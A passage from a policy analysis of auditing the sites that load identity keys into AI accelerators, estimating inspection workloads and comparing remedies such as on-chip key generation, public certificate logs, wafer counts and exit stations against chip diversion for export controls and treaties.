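The number of sites that load accelerator keys is probably small. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominate the production of advanced chips. But these factories make wafers, and an accelerator may get its key at a testing firm instead. Nobody has published a list of the sites that load the keys. Ansari also warns that production may become less concentrated before the hardware for stronger controls is ready.

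For a rough estimate of the work, assume that the scheme covers 20 sites: 15 that load keys and five that only generate or sign identities. The GSMA allows ten person-days for a site that generates and loads eUICC data and seven for one that only generates data. With a full audit every year, this comes to

15 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 185 person-days

A two-day surprise visit by two auditors to each site adds 80 person-days. If five sites a year also need a two-day repeat audit, that adds 20:

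185 + 80 + 20 = 285 person-days a year

If each auditor spends 120 days a year on site and the rest travelling, preparing and writing, the scheme would need two or three auditors for the work, plus a few more so that the two auditors in each pair could come from different employers. Even if accelerator sites took twice as long to audit as eUICC sites, the total would be only 570 person-days, a trivial expense compared with the price of the chips.

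The GSMA's strongest means of enforcing accreditation is to deny EUM certificates to manufacturers that lack it. Accelerators have no equivalent yet, because Nvidia runs its own root and can sign without anyone's permission. A regulator could create one by publishing a list of the signing keys it accepts and requiring a listed key for an export licence. A chip maker whose site lost accreditation would then lose foreign sales, which is a much stronger incentive than a bad audit report.

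### When the supplier is the suspect

SAS protects a customer from thieves whom the supplier also wants to stop. A SIM maker whose keys leak may lose its customers, so it has good reason to catch a dishonest employee. The auditors mostly help the site do what it already wants to do.

The supplier's interests may be different with export controls. A chip maker earns as much from an accelerator that ends up in China as from one that stays in Malaysia, unless the diversion is discovered. According to Infobae, Nvidia said in October 2026 that the authorities and the press had found only an insignificant diversion of controlled products. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has issued a false identity. Still, a company that considers smuggling insignificant has less reason than its regulator to spend money preventing it.

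The state where the site is located may also want false identities, especially if a treaty limits how many accelerators it can have. The controls in FS.18 get weaker as the suspect gets more powerful:

| Suspect | What they could do | How well SAS controls would work |
|---|---|---|
| One employee | Copy a key or pocket a chip | Fairly well, because most sensitive tasks also involve an honest colleague |
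| Several employees | Sign false records for each other | Less well, though staff from another department may notice |
| The company's management | Instruct both witnesses, change the software and prepare the records | Badly, because the people who do the checking work for the suspect |
| The host state | Order the company to cooperate and keep quiet, or refuse visas to auditors | Hardly at all |

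Dual control requires a thief to corrupt a second person, but a manager can give both employees the same order. Reconciliation has the same weakness if one company records all the numbers. SAS relies on the site to disclose the areas where it handles sensitive assets, so auditors won't know about a second testing machine in a rented building that the site doesn't mention.

Anyone with access to the signing HSM can create a false identity without a testing machine, so auditors could spend a week on the factory floor without seeing anything wrong.

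Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) asks for chips whose security features make sense even to a government that doesn't trust the designer, but leaves attacks on the supply chain unsolved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report by the research organization RAND, points out that most work on hardware security treats the factory, not the designer, as the threat. If the designer is also a suspect, a verifier has to worry about how the chips generate their keys and what the designer might do with its power to sign firmware. For instance, the designer could sign firmware that makes a chip reveal its key, which no inspection of the factory would find.

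Two older objections also apply. Even with yearly audits and a surprise visit, auditors would be at a key-loading site seven days a year, or about 2% of the time. The audits also would not catch a product flaw like the one in Kigen's eUICC. Such a flaw is worse for export controls than for SIMs because the accelerator's owner may be the smuggler.

### Remedies that don't depend on an honest site

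There are several ways to reduce the regulator's dependence on the site. Most of them work against only one of the two frauds:

| Remedy | Effect on copied keys | Effect on false identities |
|---|---|---|
| The chip generates its own key | Leaves the factory's computers with nothing to copy | None |
| A third party holds the signing key | None | Limits how many the site can create |
| A public log of certificates | None | Forces the site to create them in public |
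| Matching wafers to certificates | None | Reveals extra certificates, but not a swap |
| Resident inspectors | Makes copying on site riskier | Makes it harder to move chips or rejects unseen |

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends that chips generate their own key pairs. This is probably the most useful change, because it leaves no copy for an insider to steal. However, a dishonest designer could make the chip's random numbers predictable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking for this by taking a random sample of chips apart layer by layer and comparing them with the design. This destroys the sampled chips and requires the designer to disclose at least the part of the design that handles keys.

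If a third party controls the signing HSM, the testing machine has to send it a request for every accelerator. The third party can refuse to sign the same public key twice and stop once it has issued as many certificates as the site has declared chips. But it can't tell whether a request came from a chip. Caliptra's check value doesn't prove that it did, because a chip maker that knows the shared secret can calculate the value without a chip. The chip maker would object, with some justification, that a fault at the third party could stop its production line. The chip maker could keep its own signing key, since the regulator could require a second certificate from the third party.

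A public log is a list of certificates that anyone can read and its operator can only extend. In the simplest version, the operator calculates a new check value for each entry from the previous one:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, certificateₙ)

If the operator later changes or deletes an entry, all the following values change, and anyone who has kept an earlier value can detect it. Web browsers use similar logs to expose false website certificates. A regulator would accept only accelerators in the log. Customers could look up the chips they had bought, and researchers could search for repeated keys, as Parsovs did in Estonia. Chip makers wouldn't like competitors counting their output. The log could contain a hash of each public key instead of the certificate, which would still reveal repeats. The total would remain visible, however, and it is the figure the regulator most needs to compare with other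 records.

One such record is the number of wafers. Suppose that a factory delivers 1,000 wafers, each with 60 chips, and the testing site reports 48,000 certificates and 12,000 rejects:

1,000 × 60 = 48,000 + 12,000

If 100 of the certificates are false, only 47,900 chips are good and 12,100 must be rejects. An inspector who counts the rejects before the site destroys them will find 100 too many. The inspector has to count the actual rejects rather than estimate them from the usual failure rate, because an error of one percentage point in that rate would hide 600 chips. The wafer figure should come from a different company. Some accelerators contain two large chips in one package, so the site would have to count both chips and packages.

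The wafer count doesn't reveal a swap, in which a site leaves 100 good accelerators without certificates and issues 100 false certificates instead. The totals still match, and the unregistered accelerators can go to a smuggler. To prevent this, somebody has to check each accelerator against its certificate.

Resident inspectors could do that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty text, provides for in-person inspectors at data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers them for chip factories, along with cameras, interviews with employees and inventory audits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests keeping one representative of each major group of countries on site at all times.

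*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an extra processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure, that checks or restricts what an AI chip does. This is a more ambitious device than an identity key. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which sets out a plan for overseeing the device's production, rightly treats the participating states as the main attackers. Because those states will know the oversight procedures anyway, it recommends publishing them so that independent experts can look for weaknesses. It also recommends having intelligence agencies try to break into the production process, with a reward for success.

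Its most practical idea for a regulator is to have an independent party test the chips, with each production line sending its chips to randomly chosen testing facilities and each customer receiving a random mixture. A conspirator who had corrupted one facility couldn't ensure that a particular batch went there or that the intended customer received it. Chip makers could adopt this without letting a foreign official into their buildings, although it would complicate their deliveries.

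Permanent staff are expensive. One inspector on each of three daily shifts at the 15 key-loading sites would require

15 × 3 × 365 = 16,425 inspector-days a year

This is nearly 60 times the 285 days for visiting auditors, and a second group of countries would double it. Even then, an inspector beside a testing machine can't see which keys pass through it. The expense might make sense under a treaty between rivals, but an export regulator would get more for its money from on-chip keys and a public log.

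### Finding 100 false identities among a million

The regulator can also look for false identities after the accelerators have been delivered. Inspectors choose entries at random from a register of accelerators, travel to the registered addresses and watch each accelerator sign a fresh random number. They have to visit in person because an ordinary computer with the right key could give the same answer over the internet. The visits would also reveal when an accelerator has been smuggled elsewhere and another machine is answering with a copy of its key.

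If the inspectors check 1,000 entries, the chance that they find at least one false identity is

1 − (1 − 100 ÷ 1,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

For a 95% chance, they need

ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000 checks

Assuming ten minutes for each accelerator and an eight-hour day, without travel, the work would be:

| Accelerators checked | Chance of finding at least one of the 100 | Inspector-days |
|---|---|---|
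| 1,000 | 9.5% | 21 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 208 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 625 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 20,833 |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests running extensive tests on 1,000 out of a million finished devices. If 1,000 of the million are compromised, it calculates a 63% chance of catching at least one. (A footnote labels this as the chance of catching none, but the formula gives the chance of catching at least one.) If only 100 are compromised, the chance falls to the 9.5% in the table. Random checks are therefore much more likely to expose large-scale fraud than a small operation, though a smuggler may need only 100 accelerators to supply one customer.

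Inspectors can improve their chances by looking where fraud is more likely. If a tenth of the register contains 90 of the 100 false identities, 1,000 checks in that tenth give a chance of

1 − (1 − 90 ÷ 100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 59%

Smugglers will try to avoid looking suspicious, so some checks should remain random. A single false identity is enough to justify stopping certificates from the site that issued it and examining the site's other output.

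A full count at the customers' premises would take more than 20,000 inspector-days, and owners could move accelerators from one building to the next between visits. It is much easier to count them at the factory, where every accelerator passes through a few testing machines anyway. The regulator could install its own station at the exit. Each accelerator would sign a random number there, and the station would look for its public key in the log before the site sealed the box. At ten seconds each, a million accelerators would need

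1,000,000 × 10 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 2,778 hours

One station running day and night would finish in about 116 days, and several could share the work. A certificate in the log would be suspect if its accelerator never passed through a station, and an accelerator without a certificate would have to stay in the building. The station would catch the swap that the wafer count misses, as long as no accelerator leaves by another exit.

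A dummy in an accelerator's housing, containing a small computer and a false key, could pass the exit station's check, so inspectors would still have to open a few accelerators. The station also can't detect that a key has been copied, because the real accelerator still gives the correct response. It therefore works best with chips that generate their own keys. An exit station, chips of this kind, a public log and ordinary site accreditation to protect the equipment would be a sensible minimum for an export regulator. Inspectors in the field would still have to find out where the accelerators went.

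### Access to sites in Taiwan, South Korea and China

Foreign auditors already work in all three places, because companies there want GSMA or Common Criteria certificates and invite the auditors in. A regulator can get the same access by making it a condition of accreditation, but can't enter a foreign factory if the host government objects.

An official American inspection programme would be awkward in Taiwan because the United States has no formal diplomatic relations with the island. Private auditors working for the regulator would avoid most of this difficulty. The factories would probably worry more about their customers' secrets, since a packaging or testing firm may handle competing designs in the same hall. Limiting the audit to the key-loading equipment, the signing system and the counts would help, because auditors can check these without seeing how an accelerator does its calculations.

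South Korea is an American ally, and it has officials who know how to supervise this kind of evaluation because it takes part in the international Common Criteria arrangement. These officials could audit Korean sites jointly with the regulator's auditors. South Korea and Taiwan both restrict the transfer of advanced chip technology abroad, so auditors might have to leave their detailed notes at the site.

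China matters less to an American export regulator, which could refuse to accept keys from Chinese sites. It would matter a great deal under a treaty on AI development, because China makes its own accelerators and the other parties would want to know that each chip had only one identity. China would expect the same access in return. If each group of countries had a representative at every site, a Chinese official would be inside TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and Taiwan would probably not agree to that. Ansari considers sovereignty the main obstacle to remotely disabling chips. Inspections are less intrusive, but governments could object to them on similar grounds.

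Mutual recognition would reduce the number of visits. Common Criteria offers only a weak precedent, because the body that certifies a product decides case by case whether to accept a foreign site certificate. A regulator could reasonably accept an ally's audit, such as a South Korean audit of a Samsung site, if both countries used the same requirements and occasionally observed each other's audits. Recognition would fail between rivals, where it is most needed, because the American and Chinese governments would not be reassured by each other's audits of domestic factories.

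The GSMA requires the two auditors to have different employers. A compromise based on this rule would give each audit team one member from the host country's side and one from the other, and a site would pass only if both agreed. Either side could then block a site for political reasons, so the treaty would need an appeals panel drawn from countries that both sides accept.

If a site refuses to let the auditors in, the regulator can stop recognizing its keys. That is a serious threat to a company that needs American export licences, and such a company could move its key loading to a more open country. The threat has little effect on a factory that makes accelerators only for its own government.
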